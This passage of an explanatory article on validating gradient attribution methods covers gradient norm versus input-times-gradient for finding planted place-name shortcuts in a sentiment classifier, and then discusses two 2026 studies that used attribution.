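| Dot product, absolute value | 70% | 58% | 79% |

The gradient norm does best on all five copies. If it and the absolute dot product were equally good, one of them would still lead on all five about 6% of the time, since 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. Leading on all five is weak evidence by itself, but the norm's lowest score is also higher than the absolute dot product's highest. The dot product gives the planted name the right sign in only 57% of reviews, so she decides not to use its signs.

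She then uses the gradient norm to rank the tokens in 5,000 reviews with the original classifier. "Leeds" appears in 200 of them and ranks first in 62, compared with about 5 expected by chance. "Bath" appears in 150 and ranks first in 40. She replaces each name with another town, and then with the mask token, and records the average fall in the output. As a control, she does the same with random tokens, replacing each with another word of the same kind or with the mask.

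| Token replaced | Fall with a similar word | Fall with the mask token |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Bath | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Random tokens | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both replacements show that "Leeds" pushes the classifier towards "negative", so they supply the sign that the gradient norm lacks. The results for "Bath" conflict, which can happen because using another town name tests whether Bath matters more than other towns, while using the mask tests whether naming a town matters. The classifier may respond to any town name in those reviews, or the mask itself may distort its output. She reports "Leeds" as a confirmed shortcut and "Bath" as unresolved. She also reports that the gradient norm and the absolute dot product share only three of their top five tokens on average.

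If she had suspected "Leeds" from the start, she could have skipped the attribution and gone straight to the replacements. Attribution was useful because it narrowed thousands of words to a few worth testing.

### Two objections

The planted names in this example are much simpler than most natural shortcuts. Each one determines the label by itself, while a real place name might only shift the probability a little and might appear alongside other clues. A method that finds the planted names could still miss a natural shortcut. Sarpong and Commey list this as the main limitation of the planted-shortcut test, which has to match the problem the developer suspects.

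She can reduce the mismatch by planting weaker shortcuts, such as names that match the label in 80% of the extra reviews. But this makes the answer less certain, because a copy may classify some reviews by their other words. To address this, she can replace the planted name in each test review and count only the reviews where the output changes substantially. If the gradient norm does better for strong shortcuts and the dot product does better for weak ones, the test gives no general reason to prefer either.

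The copies also have to resemble the original in architecture and training. The better method differed between BERT and an LSTM on the same planted tokens, so a small copy can't substitute for a large model. Developers who can use a model only through a company's interface usually can't get its gradients and have to rely on replacements.

The raw gradient is simpler than input-times-gradient, but it saves almost no time. Both need one backward pass, and the dot product then adds only one multiplication and one addition per dimension, so a developer can easily compute both scores at once.

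The gradient norm can be used without defending a choice of reference, although it still depends on how the embedding dimensions are scaled. A researcher with both scores may be tempted to keep the more pleasing one, so the procedure bases the choice on copies with a known answer.

Validation takes the most work, since the developer in the example had to train five models. It isn't worthwhile for a single short text. Replacing each token of a 40-token review separately takes 41 forward passes, including one for the original, and measures the effects directly, though it can still miss cases where either of two words would be enough to produce the prediction. Validation makes more sense for long texts or for a search through many predictions.

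### How two recent studies handled the choice

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) studied which words of a story help a language model's internal activity predict a reader's brain activity, and whether the same words help the model predict the next word. They used integrated gradients for their main results and repeated the analysis with input-times-gradient and SmoothGrad. They also masked the top-scored words to check that those words mattered for each task.

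Repeating an analysis with another method is most useful when the methods rest on different assumptions. Integrated gradients and input-times-gradient both multiply by the input, so they could share an error. SmoothGrad averages gradients and doesn't need that multiplication, so it is a more informative check than integrated gradients. The main conclusions of Proietti and colleagues are about groups of words, such as recent words or words with a grammatical role. An average over many words can be accurate even if the scores for individual tokens are wrong, provided that the errors don't favour one group.

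In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) used a single attribution method and limited their claims about it. They gave language models 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels was more common. The order of the texts shouldn't affect the answer, but for every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst orders. For three models, they computed input-times-gradient for the contrast between the two labels, took the magnitude, and combined the token scores within each text. Texts in much of the middle scored lower than those near the beginning and end.

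Chen and colleagues describe these profiles as "descriptive rather than causal evidence". Taking magnitudes avoids relying on signs that may be wrong, and the main finding doesn't depend on the scores, because it comes from changing the order and measuring accuracy. The profiles are harder to interpret because high scores near the edges of a prompt may reflect position rather than content, as with attention sinks, so they don't prove that the texts there decided the answer. Plotting the gradient norm from the same backward pass alongside the profiles would have shown whether the pattern depended on multiplying by the input.
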